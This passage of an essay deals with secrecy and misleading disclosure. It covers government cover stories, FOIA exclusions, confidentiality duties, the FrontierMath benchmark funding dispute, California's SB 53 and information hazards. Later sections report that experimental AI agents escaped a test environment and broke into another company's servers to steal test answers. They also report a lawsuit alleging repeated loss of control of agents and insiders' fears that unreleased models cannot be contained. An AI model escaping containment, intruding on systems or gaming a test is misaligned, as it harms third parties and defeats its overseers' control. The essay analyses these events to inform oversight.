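Neither wording is in force today. The Department of Defense's *DoDM 5205.07-V1* cancelled the 2004 guidance in June 2015, and the department's *Special Access Program Security Manual* (2025) replaced that manual on January 17, 2025. The current manual requires every program to have an operations security plan, but its general provisions contain no rule on cover stories and its glossary doesn't define the term. The Pentagon may still use cover stories, since the guidance for individual programs is often classified.

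### Neither confirming nor denying

In 1974 the CIA tried to raise a sunken Soviet submarine from the Pacific floor with a ship called the *Hughes Glomar Explorer*. The cover story was that the billionaire Howard Hughes was mining the seabed for manganese. Reporters found out, and the CIA's director asked editors not to publish. Harriet Phillippi, a journalist, then used the Freedom of Information Act to request the agency's records of those appeals to the press.

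An agency that withholds a record normally admits that it has the record and cites a legal ground for keeping it secret. In *Phillippi v. CIA* (1976), that admission would have confirmed that the CIA was involved, so the agency replied that it could neither confirm nor deny that any such records existed. A federal appeals court accepted that such a reply could be legitimate, but it required the CIA to explain its reasons publicly in as much detail as it could before the judge considered any secret explanation.

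Lawyers still call this refusal to confirm or deny a "Glomar response". Executive Order 13526, the 2009 order on classified information, allows it when whether the records exist is itself classified. Like any refusal, it protects a secret only if the agency also uses it when it has nothing to hide.

If the CIA had falsely told Phillippi "We have no records," she would probably have given up. Instead, she knew that the CIA had not answered her, so she could take it to court, where a judge could examine its reasons. A false denial hides both the secret and the fact that there is a decision to challenge.

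### The dispute over excluded records

For some records, the US government preferred to deny that they existed. In 1986 Congress let agencies treat three kinds of especially sensitive records as if the Freedom of Information Act did not apply to them. These were records about informants, criminal investigations whose targets don't know about them, and classified FBI work on intelligence and terrorism. Justice Department guidance from 1987 advised agencies to tell requesters that no responsive records existed.

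In *Islamic Shura Council v. FBI* (2011), Muslim organizations and individuals in Southern California sued after they asked for the FBI's records about them and received very little. The government gave the court the same incomplete account of its files that it had given the plaintiffs. Judge Cormac Carney discovered this only after he demanded to see the documents in private. The government argued that national security sometimes required it to mislead the court. Carney rejected this argument and wrote that nothing could excuse the government from its duty to be honest with a judge.

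Carney nevertheless let the FBI withhold the records from the people who had requested them. He objected to the false account given to the court, which could not review the secrecy without knowing what was being withheld. He later ordered the government to pay some of the plaintiffs' legal costs as a penalty. An appeals court reversed that order in 2013 on procedural grounds, without approving of the deception.

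In March 2011, while the case was going on, the Justice Department proposed to write the practice into its regulations. Its staff would answer requests for excluded records as if the records did not exist. The department denied that this was lying. It argued in a letter to Congress that people who use the Act are asking for records the Act covers, so it is accurate to tell them that no records responsive to their request exist. But hardly anyone outside the government would understand the reply that way, and it was useful because they wouldn't, so even on its own account the department was misleading people with a true statement.

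Civil liberties groups and senators from both parties objected, and the department withdrew the proposal that November. In 2012 it advised agencies to tell every requester, in a standard notice, that Congress has excluded three categories of records from the Act, that the reply covers only records subject to the Act, and that all requesters get the same notice whether or not excluded records exist.

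The target of a secret investigation learns nothing from this notice, because everyone else receives it too. Its drawback is that people about whom the government has no records can no longer be sure of that. But they are uncertain about something the government is keeping secret, and nobody has told them anything false. For 25 years the government had defended a misleading reply as necessary, although adding two or three sentences would have been enough.

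### Weather research and the U-2

Some secrets are harder to protect by refusing to comment, because people can see that something is going on. In 1956 the CIA began flying a new spy plane, the U-2, from bases in allied countries, where observers near the runways would notice it. That May the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics, a civilian research agency, announced that the plane would study high-altitude weather. The story was partly true, since some U-2s did carry weather instruments and the committee published some of the results.

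According to *The CIA and the U-2 Program* (1998), the agency's declassified history by Gregory Pedlow and Donald Welzenbach, Soviet radar detected the first U-2 flights over the Soviet Union in July 1956, and Moscow protested within days. The United States replied that none of its *military* planes had been there, which was technically correct because the CIA was a civilian agency.

For the next four years, both governments knew about the flights and neither discussed them openly, much like the writer and the reviewer who talk about real estate at a party. The silence suited Soviet leaders, who did not want to admit that they could not shoot the planes down. But the American public did not know about the flights, and people who read about the weather plane had no idea that their government was taking a serious risk.

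On May 1, 1960, a Soviet missile brought down a U-2 flown by Francis Gary Powers. American officials assumed he was dead. NASA announced that a weather plane was missing and that its pilot had reported trouble with his oxygen over Turkey. Officials showed reporters a U-2 in NASA markings, and a State Department spokesman said there had been no deliberate attempt to violate Soviet airspace. On May 7 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, revealed that he had the wreckage and Powers, who was alive and had confessed.

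President Eisenhower admitted the flights a few days later, and a summit with Khrushchev in Paris collapsed that month. The lie was only one of the causes. Khrushchev was also angry about the flight itself, and the two sides were already far apart over Berlin. But the lie let him prove to the world that the American government had deceived its own citizens. Eisenhower later told the journalist David Kraslow that the lie was his greatest regret as president. If officials had declined to comment until they knew what had happened to Powers, they would still have faced a crisis over the flight, but Khrushchev would have had no false story to expose.

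NASA was less than two years old and presented itself to other countries as a peaceful scientific agency. Because it had lent its name to a CIA cover story, foreign governments now had a reason to question its other projects.

### The vaccination campaign in Pakistan

In early 2011 the CIA suspected that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. It recruited a local doctor, Shakil Afridi, to run a hepatitis B vaccination campaign in the city, hoping to get DNA from children in the compound. *The Guardian* reported in July 2011 that the campaign had started in a poorer part of the city to look more convincing, and had moved on without giving the children there their second dose. The vaccine was apparently real, but the campaign's stated purpose was false, and so was its implied promise of protection. The plan to obtain DNA seems to have failed, and American forces killed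 bin Laden in May 2011 without that evidence.

The Pakistani Taliban had long told parents that vaccination was a Western plot, and now they could point to a case in which it partly was. *In Vaccines We Trust?* (2022), by the economists Monica Martinez-Bravo and Andreas Stegmann, compares children who were due for routine vaccines before the news broke with children who were due afterward, across districts with different levels of support for Islamist parties. Parents in districts with more support were presumably more likely to hear and believe the Taliban's message. The method, called difference-in-differences, tests whether vaccination changed more in those districts than elsewhere. Anything that affected the whole country equally, such as a national vaccine shortage, cancels out.

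Vaccination rates fell by 12 to 20 percent for each standard deviation of additional support for Islamist parties. (A standard deviation measures how much districts typically differ from the average.) This figure compares districts with one another, so it doesn't measure how far vaccination fell in Pakistan as a whole. It also combines the effect of the news with that of the Taliban's propaganda. And it depends on the assumption that the districts would otherwise have followed similar paths, which may not hold where violence was rising. Still, the children who missed vaccines against diseases such as polio and measles had nothing to do with the hunt for bin Laden.

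In January 2013 the deans of 12 American schools of public health protested to President Obama about the CIA's use of vaccination programs in its operations. The White House replied in May 2014 that the CIA's director had ordered the agency to stop the practice in August 2013. The promise was worth making, but Pakistani parents had just learned not to believe the American government.

Weather research and vaccination made good cover because people trusted them and did not expect spies. A cover story of this kind relies on trust in an institution that honest people also depend on, and when the story fails, much of the harm falls on those people. We should be careful about generalizing from the two cases, because we rarely hear about the cover stories that worked. But a planner who considers only the risks to the operation will overlook the harm to children in other districts.

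### Does it matter who the story is for?

The usual defense of cover stories is that they are aimed at enemies, who have no claim to the truth. In 1625 the Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius argued that a false statement is a lie only if it violates a right of the person addressed, and that an enemy in war has no such right. The defense is plausible when a double agent passes false plans to a hostile intelligence service, because nobody else reads the plans and the service wants to use them to do harm.

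A press release is different because the public reads it too. Defenders can reply that officials foresee misleading the public without intending to, as a general may foresee civilian deaths without aiming at civilians. The American military drew a similar line in Joint Publication 3-13.4, its 2012 manual on deception, which told planners not to intentionally target or mislead the American public, Congress or the news media.

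The comparison fails for most cover stories because they depend on the public believing them, whereas a general who bombs a factory doesn't need civilians to die. If American reporters had openly doubted the weather-plane story, foreign governments would have doubted it too. The officials who showed reporters a U-2 in NASA markings wanted those reporters to believe them. In Abbottabad, the vaccination campaign could reach the compound only if ordinary parents believed it was real.

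Colleagues also make decisions based on what they hear. The Pentagon's 1992 draft aimed its cover stories at anyone without a need to know, such as an engineer in the next office. An engineer who believes in a fictitious project may turn down another job to join it, or spend months working on a problem that doesn't exist.

The defense that the enemy has no right to the truth also assumes that the enemy doesn't already know it. When he does, as with the U-2, the story mainly deceives people who have a right to judge what their government is doing. So the defense answers only part of the objection, though a government may still be justified in using some cover stories. An undercover officer's false name, for example, may protect her life, and it misleads relatively few innocent people.

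Publishing the rules makes cover stories somewhat easier to defend, since citizens can then accept or reject the policy, as Bok's publicity test requires. But as the Federation of American Scientists pointed out, if people know that the department may invent plausible projects, they have less reason to believe it when it describes a real one.

### What classification may not hide

American rules forbid some uses of secrecy. Under Executive Order 13526, officials may not classify information to conceal violations of law, inefficiency or administrative error, or to prevent embarrassment to a person or agency. They also may not classify basic scientific research not clearly related to national security. People with authorized access are expected to challenge the classification of anything they believe in good faith should not be classified, and agencies may not punish them for doing so. The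 Department of Defense's 2004 guidance counted knowingly or negligently classifying information against these rules as a security violation, alongside leaks.

These limits depend on officials' motives. If a report describes both an illegal act and a working weapon, the government can keep it secret because of the weapon, even if the officials responsible are glad that secrecy also hides the illegal act. An outsider can rarely prove which motive led to the decision.

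Insiders are better placed to object, but they have to use channels that the program controls. The Department of Defense's 1995 supplement required challenges to classification to go through the program's own security officers. The department's current manual lets staff report fraud, waste, abuse and corruption without asking their managers, and requires every facility to display instructions for doing so. However, staff must use only the hotlines provided by the security director for special access programs, because a call to an ordinary hotline could expose the program. The people who receive the complaint therefore have a stake in the program's secrecy too.

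Congress provides an outside check, but a narrow one for the most secret programs. The Department of Defense's 2004 rules allowed members of the defense committees access to all special access programs except "waived" ones, for which the Secretary of Defense had waived the normal reporting requirements. The Air Force's *AFPD16-7* (2017) normally limits access to waived programs to the chair, the ranking minority member and the staff directors of the relevant committees. According to the trade publication Inside Defense, the Pentagon has sometimes made programs secret to avoid oversight rules.

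A cover story weakens all these limits. Someone who thinks a secret program is a weather study has no reason to ask a member of Congress to look into it, as they at least could if they knew it was secret. The executive order restricts what the government may classify, but it doesn't set a separate standard for the false accounts officials may give to protect properly classified information. A successful cover story could therefore hide wrongdoing even if no one intended it to.

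### The hardware fault and the flat "No"

The researcher's case for lying to the journalist is weaker than the CIA's. She faces no hostile power, no law authorizes her to give a false account, and an honest refusal would be enough. She would be wrong to give either of the last two answers, the invented hardware fault or "No", though they do different kinds of harm.

Falsely answering "no" is worse than blaming a hardware fault for anyone who cares whether the model is safe. The journalist asked directly about the results, and if she believes the answer, she will stop worrying about a real danger. Her readers may rely on it too. If the failed test concerned a catastrophic risk and the researcher was speaking for the company, the answer could also break California's law against materially false statements about such risks. The hardware fault story at least gives the journalist no direct assurance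 about the results.

The invented fault, however, affects more people. The company's hardware team gets blamed for a breakdown that never happened, its supplier may start an investigation, and other customers may delay their own work. If the journalist then asks, "So the tests themselves went fine?", the researcher must either say yes or refuse to answer, which makes the story about the fault look like an evasion. If the researcher says yes, they add a false denial to a cover story they may have chosen because it felt milder than one.

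The late release gives the researcher her best excuse for the cover story, because if she refuses to comment, the journalist will still think there is a 69 percent chance that the model failed. But that estimate is reasonable, and the model did fail. Although her contract forbids her to disclose the result, it doesn't entitle her company to have outsiders think the model probably passed.

Suppose instead that she had found the failure in a classified government test, and that a foreign intelligence service would read the article. She would have a stronger reason to keep the secret, and perhaps a legal duty. She could still say that she doesn't discuss testing, as the National Security Agency advised its contractors to do. The invented fault would mislead the article's other readers along with the foreign service.

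## Company secrets and the people they leave uninformed

Most safety researchers at AI companies keep secrets because they have promised to. An employee signs a confidentiality agreement when she joins, and an outside evaluator signs one before a company lets her test an unreleased model. If a journalist asks either of them why she won't discuss a failed test, she can truthfully answer that she promised not to. That promise is a good reason to keep quiet, but the people who go without the information didn't sign anything, and some of them may have had a claim to it before she made her promise.

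### What a promise of silence can justify

Lee's *Four Arguments for Confidentiality* summarizes Bok's four arguments for keeping confidences. People need control over personal information to protect their privacy and guard against danger. They also need to be able to share secrets, because relationships depend on it. Anyone who promises silence gives up some freedom to speak and so takes on an obligation. The promise carries extra weight when professionals make it, because their confidentiality is useful to society. For example, patients will ask doctors for help with problems they would otherwise hide.

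The first two arguments fit a patient or a friend much better than a company with a failed test, but the other two do apply to the company. If it could not rely on its researchers' promises, it would probably tell fewer researchers about failures, and some of those left out could have helped fix them.

Bok (1983) did not think these arguments could justify every confidence. In *The Limits of Confidentiality*, she pointed out that accountants, bankers and social workers had begun to claim the same duty of secrecy as doctors, lawyers and priests, partly to strengthen their claim to professional status. She concluded that confidentiality rests on respect for persons, so it can't justify secrecy that undermines that respect.

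A promise also can't cancel a debt to someone else. If Ana owes Ben $100 and promises Carl she will never pay it, she still owes Ben, because only Ben can release her. Duties to inform work the same way. Suppose the researcher is running a study in which volunteers talk to a chatbot, and she learns it has given some of them dangerous medical advice. Her contract may forbid her to discuss the chatbot's failures. But she invited the volunteers to take part, and they rely on her to tell them if something goes wrong, so she has a duty to them that her employer can't release her from.

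The journalist would like to know about the failed test, but she has a weaker claim than the volunteers because the researcher has not asked her to rely on anything. The researcher's promise of confidentiality to her employer is normally enough reason not to tell her. But that promise conflicts with the researcher's commitment to the volunteers, and she has to break one of them. She should warn the volunteers, though she may still owe her employer an explanation.

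Sometimes a third party has a claim even though nobody invited her to rely on anything. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, told his psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. Nobody warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, and he killed her. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a therapist who knows, or should know, that a patient is a serious danger to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person, which can mean breaking a confidence.

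Critics of such rules argue that once patients know therapists may warn people, the dangerous ones will keep their plans to themselves, and therapists will lose the chance to talk them out of those plans. AI companies could likewise stop giving outside evaluators access if evaluators published whatever worried them. The objection is serious, but it is about which rule best protects third parties, so anyone who makes it already accepts that third parties matter. It is also weaker for evaluators than for therapists. A therapist can help a patient, and make other people safer, without telling anyone what the patient said. An evaluator who is never allowed to tell outsiders anything can help the company improve its model, but she can't help outsiders decide whether to trust it.

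### The FrontierMath contract

Epoch AI, an organization that studies AI progress, ran into this kind of difficulty with FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark (a standard set of problems for comparing models). The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that more than 60 mathematicians wrote the problems, many of which would take a specialist hours or days. The problems were new and unpublished, so no model could have been trained on the answers. When Epoch introduced the benchmark in November 2024, leading models solved less than 2 percent of the problems.

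OpenAI had paid for the work. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, the company commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and had access to the problems and their solutions, apart from a set of 50 whose solutions Epoch would hold back. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement. It asked before the November announcement but received permission only shortly before December 20, when OpenAI announced a new model, o3. OpenAI said o3 had solved about 25 percent of the problems.

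Epoch's full funding arrangement became public in stages. In January 2025, one of its contractors complained online that Epoch had not kept contributing mathematicians informed. Meyer (2025) reports in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal* that Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologized and said the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the funding earlier.

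| Date | What Epoch or OpenAI disclosed | What most outsiders still did not know |
|---|---|---|
| 2024, while mathematicians were writing problems | Epoch told some of them that an AI company was paying, without naming it | That the company was OpenAI and could see their work |
| November 2024 | Epoch announced a benchmark of unpublished problems | That OpenAI had paid for the problems and owned them |
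| December 20, 2024 | Epoch's paper thanked OpenAI for its "support", and OpenAI announced o3's score | That OpenAI had many of the problems and solutions |
| Mid-January 2025 | Besiroglu confirmed that OpenAI had access to "a large fraction" of them | That OpenAI owned the problems |
| Later in January 2025 | Epoch explained who owned the problems, who could see them, and what it had needed permission to disclose | How much OpenAI had paid |

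Besiroglu said that the contract barred Epoch from disclosing the funding source and OpenAI's access to the data. Epoch later said that the contract did not stop it from telling contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work, so it could have told every mathematician at least that much. Epoch accepts that many of them didn't know, and that it should have been more systematic and open with them.

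A mathematician might have cared about this for several reasons. Some people would not want to help an AI company make its models more capable, and others would charge a company more than a research organization. Contributors had also signed their own confidentiality agreements, and Epoch had told them not to email their problems or put them into online editing tools. Someone who can't email a problem to a colleague will naturally assume that the companies whose models it is meant to test don't have it.

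Readers of the o3 announcement had a different concern. A company with its own copy of a test can improve its score without training on the problems, by running each experimental model on the test and keeping the changes that raise the score. OpenAI had promised Epoch, but only verbally, that it would not train on the problems. One of its researchers said publicly that the company had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o3 at all. That may well be true, but people comparing o3's 25 percent with the earlier 2 percent did not know that OpenAI had the test in advance. The AI critic Gary Marcus called the presentation "manipulative and disgraceful".

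### When the silence began to mislead

Epoch's silence misled the mathematicians from the start. People who write a test under strict security expect the organizer to tell them if one of the companies being tested will get a copy, so the silence meets Carson's condition of a clear expectation. Some commentators thought the omission did little harm, since OpenAI could have hired its own mathematicians. They may be right, but if the contributors had known who the customer was, they could have weighed that argument themselves.

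Epoch's silence began to mislead the wider public in November, when Epoch described the problems as unpublished. That was true, but readers took it to mean that no AI company had them. At least one news site reported that the problems stayed unpublished so that AI companies couldn't train on them. If Epoch had published nothing until OpenAI gave permission, the public would have been uninformed about the arrangement but not mistaken about it. Epoch told a half-truth by describing the test's security and leaving out OpenAI's access. The December acknowledgment was only a little better, because "support" could mean anything from free computing time to owning the whole test.

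Whether Epoch *deceived* anyone depends on what it intended. It had asked for permission to name OpenAI before the announcement, which suggests that it did not want readers to stay misinformed. But anyone at Epoch who knew about OpenAI's access could have guessed how readers would understand "unpublished". Epoch has admitted to something closest to Saul's negligent misleading, where someone takes too little care to prevent a false impression. OpenAI, which could have given permission in November and has said less about why it waited, is harder to judge.

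By November, Epoch had no good options. It could break its promise to OpenAI, postpone a project that dozens of people had worked on for months, or publish without mentioning the sponsor. Epoch made the decisive choice earlier, when it signed a contract that let OpenAI control what Epoch could tell people. It knew then that it would have to recruit mathematicians and present the benchmark to the public, and that both would want to know who was paying. The contract explains Epoch's silence in November, but not why Epoch agreed to those terms. Besiroglu later said that Epoch should have made openness with the contributors a non-negotiable condition.

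OpenAI might then have turned down the deal, and FrontierMath might have been smaller or never existed. That would have been a real loss, since the benchmark was useful. But Epoch would have chosen that loss for itself, whereas the contract put the burden on mathematicians who had no say.

Epoch has since promised to let all contributors see who is funding a benchmark and who will have access to the data before they agree to take part, and to publish the same information without being asked. It also said it was contacting the FrontierMath contributors individually. Our World in Data, which publishes FrontierMath scores, now tells readers that the benchmark was funded by OpenAI, whose models are among those tested.

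The 50 problems that Epoch held back caused another argument. Besiroglu had written as if this "holdout" set already existed, but Epoch's lead mathematician said the team was still developing it. Epoch then explained that OpenAI would receive the problems but not the solutions. In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, the economist Paul Romer critically compares OpenAI to a rich student who gets every possible exam question in advance and can pay for help with the answers. No other company had that advantage, because Epoch could not share the problems without OpenAI's written permission.

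Romer is right that "holdout" usually suggests that the company has seen neither the questions nor the answers. Epoch would have told another half-truth if it had used the word without explaining it, but it did explain, so readers could decide how much to rely on the set. Romer also expected that OpenAI would never allow an independent test of o3, though Epoch said it was free to evaluate any model on the problems and publish the results.

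### Where California draws the line

California's Senate Bill 53 would not have helped the mathematicians, even if it had been in force at the time. Its rule on misleading statements concerns catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The law does not stop developers from misleading people about their models' mathematical ability.

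Within that area, the ban on false and misleading statements also covers how a developer manages the risks. For large developers, it extends to statements about whether they follow their own "frontier AI framework". AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* explains that this document must set out their risk thresholds, safeguards and internal governance. A company largely chooses what its framework says, but it can't claim to follow the framework if it doesn't.

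The exception for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith protects people who turn out to be wrong. Suppose a spokesperson says the company's monitoring would catch a model trying to escape from a test environment, and every trial so far supports this. If a model later escapes unnoticed, the statement was false but probably lawful. But if engineers had already warned the spokesperson about two escapes, the statement would be hard to call reasonable.

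The rule on redactions follows the same idea. A company that deletes a paragraph from its safety report without saying so leaves readers thinking they have the whole report. If the company describes what kind of information it removed and why, readers know that something is missing.

One objection to a rule against misleading statements is that the safest way to obey it is to say as little as possible. Suppose one developer publishes 40 pages on how it monitors its models and gets an important detail wrong, while another publishes nothing on the subject. Only the first risks a penalty, although its readers are probably better informed. American securities law has the same weakness, because its rule against half-truths doesn't cover pure omissions.

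Senate Bill 53 partly answers the objection by requiring large developers to disclose information. They must report on each new model, review their frameworks every year, and publish any changes within 30 days. They must also send confidential summaries of internal risks to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The ban on misleading statements applies to what they write about catastrophic risk in meeting these requirements. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes the approach as trusting companies to disclose evidence about their risk management while giving government the means to check it.

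The public sees only some of this evidence. According to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*, incident reports are exempt from public records laws, and the emergency office instead publishes an anonymized summary each year. The state may share the reports with other parts of government, so officials can act on them. But someone who reads no news of an incident can't tell whether none occurred or the report is confidential.

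Many incidents don't have to be reported. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) explains that a company has to report losing control of a model only if this causes death or bodily injury. In July 2026, experimental AI agents at OpenAI got out of a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They were trying to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. At a hearing in August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local.

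OpenAI announced the attack publicly on July 21. A stricter reporting rule would not have produced an earlier warning, because OpenAI didn't know what its agents had done. KQED reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing. A company can only report what it knows, so a duty to inform works best together with a duty to look for incidents. In August, OpenAI itself asked California to strengthen the law (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

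### The complaints against OpenAI

In February 2026, within weeks of Senate Bill 53 taking effect, a watchdog group called the Midas Project made the first prominent accusation under the law. It alleged that OpenAI had violated the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. The dispute was partly about what OpenAI's own safety rules required, and the group argued that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune (2026) that the law requires very little of a company, which only has to pick a voluntary safety plan, communicate honestly about it, and not violate it. The attorney general's office said it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but did not announce a case.

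After the Hugging Face attack, California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation. His office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced a subpoena to OpenAI at the end of September, and Bonta sued on November 16.

California Attorney General Bonta alleges in *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI repeatedly assured the public that it monitored its models well and tested them in secure environments, while it broke its own policies and ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. The title page cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, both much older than Senate Bill 53. Bonta is asking for civil penalties of $2,500 per violation and a court order to change OpenAI's practices, according to Smalley's *California sues OpenAI for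 Hugging Face and other incidents* (2026).

The complaint also accuses OpenAI of withholding information from the state. Bonta says OpenAI admitted that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. It allegedly answered subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. This is a different wrong from falsely reassuring the public, because the attorney general's staff knew they were missing information and so weren't deceived about that. If the allegation is true, OpenAI failed people who had a legal right to ask and whose job was to protect others.

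None of this has gone to trial. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports since the attack and was cooperating constructively with the attorney general. He also said that the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI lab had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). That would be a fair reply to the claim that OpenAI's models are unusually hard to control, but it doesn't answer the claim that OpenAI told people its testing was safer than it was.

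### Secrets that are wrong although nobody is deceived

People who have never heard of an experimental model have no false beliefs about it, but the model can still harm them. If a company knows that the model might break into their systems and tells nobody, it denies them the chance to protect themselves or to object. For that reason, secrecy can be wrong even if the company never says anything misleading.

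Outsiders can hardly complain about a danger they don't know about, so an employee may have to tell them. Bok (1980), in *Whistleblowing and Professional Responsibilities*, describes whistleblowers as people who sound an alarm from within their own organization about neglect or abuses that threaten the public interest. She thought this was hard because whistleblowers have to dissent from their superiors or colleagues, breach loyalty to their own side, and accuse particular people of wrongdoing.

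A whistleblower dissents in the public's name, so before speaking out she should make sure her facts are right and the public would benefit from knowing them. She is also breaching a loyalty, so she should first try to get the problem fixed inside the organization, unless there is no time or her superiors would bury it. And she is accusing people, so she has to be fair to them. Bok thought an open accusation was usually fairer than an anonymous one, since others can then examine the accuser's motives.

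Other philosophers doubt that there is any disloyalty. According to an Oxford University Press textbook guide, Ronald Duska argued that a company is not the sort of thing anyone can owe loyalty to. Robert Larmer argued that stopping people from doing wrong can be a way of being loyal to them. Even if Duska is right, the researcher still made a promise, and promises bind people who feel no loyalty. Her colleagues may also have spoken freely in meetings because they trusted her to keep quiet. Her promise and their trust are reasons to disclose no more than the danger requires.

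Whether the researcher should tell outsiders about the failed test depends largely on how the company responds. If it has locked the model down and is working on the problem, she has little reason to tell them. If her managers won't listen and plan to connect the model to the internet next week, her contract is a poor reason to stay silent, because she has already raised the problem internally, the danger is close, and the people at risk can't protect themselves.

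California law similarly bars developers from enforcing agreements that would stop an employee from making the reports that Senate Bill 53 protects. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. But the law protects only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risks, so an engineer on a product team who happens to see the failed test may not be covered. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who qualifies and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted.

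The law's protection does not cover telling a reporter, but people do it anyway. On November 24, 2026, Axios published an account based on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that, according to the sources, both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and many employees no longer believed these could be released safely. The sources described models that were difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several employees said executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

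These sources partly fit Bok's description. They dissented, those who worked for the companies probably breached a loyalty, and the remarks about executives were accusations, though not very specific ones. Because the sources were anonymous, readers can't examine their motives or find out whether they tried to raise the problem internally. The number of sources partly makes up for this, since two dozen people are much less likely to share the same mistake or resentment than one person is to have it. The sources also appear to have withheld technical details that could help a rival or an attacker, so they told the public about a danger without revealing much that their employers had good reason to protect.

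Outsiders may have a stake in a company's models long before release, even though the company could argue that unreleased models are its own business. Unreleased models carried out the Hugging Face attack, and an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." An employee who reports fears about such models to the attorney general may be legally protected, but the public won't necessarily hear about those fears.

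## Withholding dangerous findings

Hazardous information is the strongest case for secrecy because its danger doesn't depend on ownership or contracts. A prompt that reliably removes a model's safeguards would be just as dangerous if nobody owned it and no contract covered it. Most of the people a researcher keeps the prompt from are the people she is protecting, whereas a company that hides a failed test to protect its sales benefits itself and leaves outsiders worse off.

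The philosopher Nick Bostrom named this kind of danger in *Information Hazards* (2011). A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Types of information hazards*, lists his categories. A data hazard is specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard is a general idea that creates a risk even without details. An attention hazard arises when someone draws attention to dangerous ideas or data, even if people already know about them.

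Data are easiest to withhold, because a researcher can announce her discovery and leave out the details. If the idea itself is dangerous, the announcement may reveal it.

### When the reason is a hint

Physicists learned in January 1939 that a neutron could split a uranium nucleus, a process called fission. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, had worried for years that a nuclear chain reaction might make a bomb possible. Around that time, a secretary at Columbia University opened a telegram by mistake, and Szilard learned its contents: "Joliot's experiments secret." Frédéric Joliot led a nuclear physics group in Paris. According to *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976), Szilard had little doubt which experiments would need secrecy. Joliot's group was indeed working on fission, although the telegram may have been about something else.

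A warning about a danger can also give people the idea of causing it. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, mention that al-Qaeda began its bioterror program because of American concern about bioterrorism. An unconvincing excuse can be informative too. When the United States said that its Space Shuttle would save money, Soviet analysts saw that the figures didn't support the claim and suspected a secret military purpose. Their government then built its own shuttle.

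Someone who holds hazardous information may be unable to explain fully why she is withholding it. Suppose she has five reasons for keeping quiet and can safely give three. If she gives only those, listeners will judge her decision as if she had no others. She can avoid this half-truth by adding that she has more reasons she can't discuss, though someone with no good reasons would say much the same thing.

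### Szilard's campaign for silence

Szilard wanted physicists outside the dictatorships to stop publishing on chain reactions. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia, first responded, "Nuts!" He thought a chain reaction unlikely and considered publication basic to scientific morality. But after German troops occupied what remained of Czechoslovakia in March 1939, Fermi reluctantly agreed to delay the group's papers because most of his colleagues wanted to.

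Szilard's friends then cabled Paris with a plan. Scientists would send their papers to journals as usual, to record who made each discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately. Two leading British physicists promised their support.

Joliot refused. According to Weart, he believed in open science, thought bombs were many years away, and doubted everyone would keep such a pact. If others published first, his group could also lose credit and funding. And he thought the secret was already out, partly because an American news service had wrongly reported that a group in Washington had announced the same result. On April 22, *Nature* published his group's estimate that each fission released three to four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that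 a chain reaction was a real possibility. Scientists in Britain and Germany soon wrote to their governments about it.

In 1940, with Europe at war, Szilard had more success. He withheld his own paper on how to build a reactor. When Louis Turner of Princeton sent him a paper that pointed the way to plutonium, Szilard replied that his own paper was secret, which implied that officials were organizing the secrecy. In fact, the government's uranium committee had left the matter to the physicists. Turner agreed to delay publication. If Szilard meant him to believe that the government was behind the request, he used a true statement to mislead Turner and protect a secret that was well worth keeping.

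That June the physicist Gregory Breit set up a committee to which journal editors sent papers on fission. The committee cleared harmless papers and circulated sensitive ones to a limited number of people. Breit expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates, so their authors would not lose credit. The wider policy was public. TIME reported during the war that two national scientific bodies had announced "voluntary censorship" of American scientific publications.

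### The graphite measurement

A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing too many. Graphite, a form of carbon, was far easier to get than the main alternative, heavy water. In April 1940 Fermi and Herbert Anderson measured carbon's neutron absorption and found it was very low. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the figure, and Fermi lost his temper. But George Pegram, a senior colleague at Columbia, eventually took Szilard's side, and Fermi kept the result secret.

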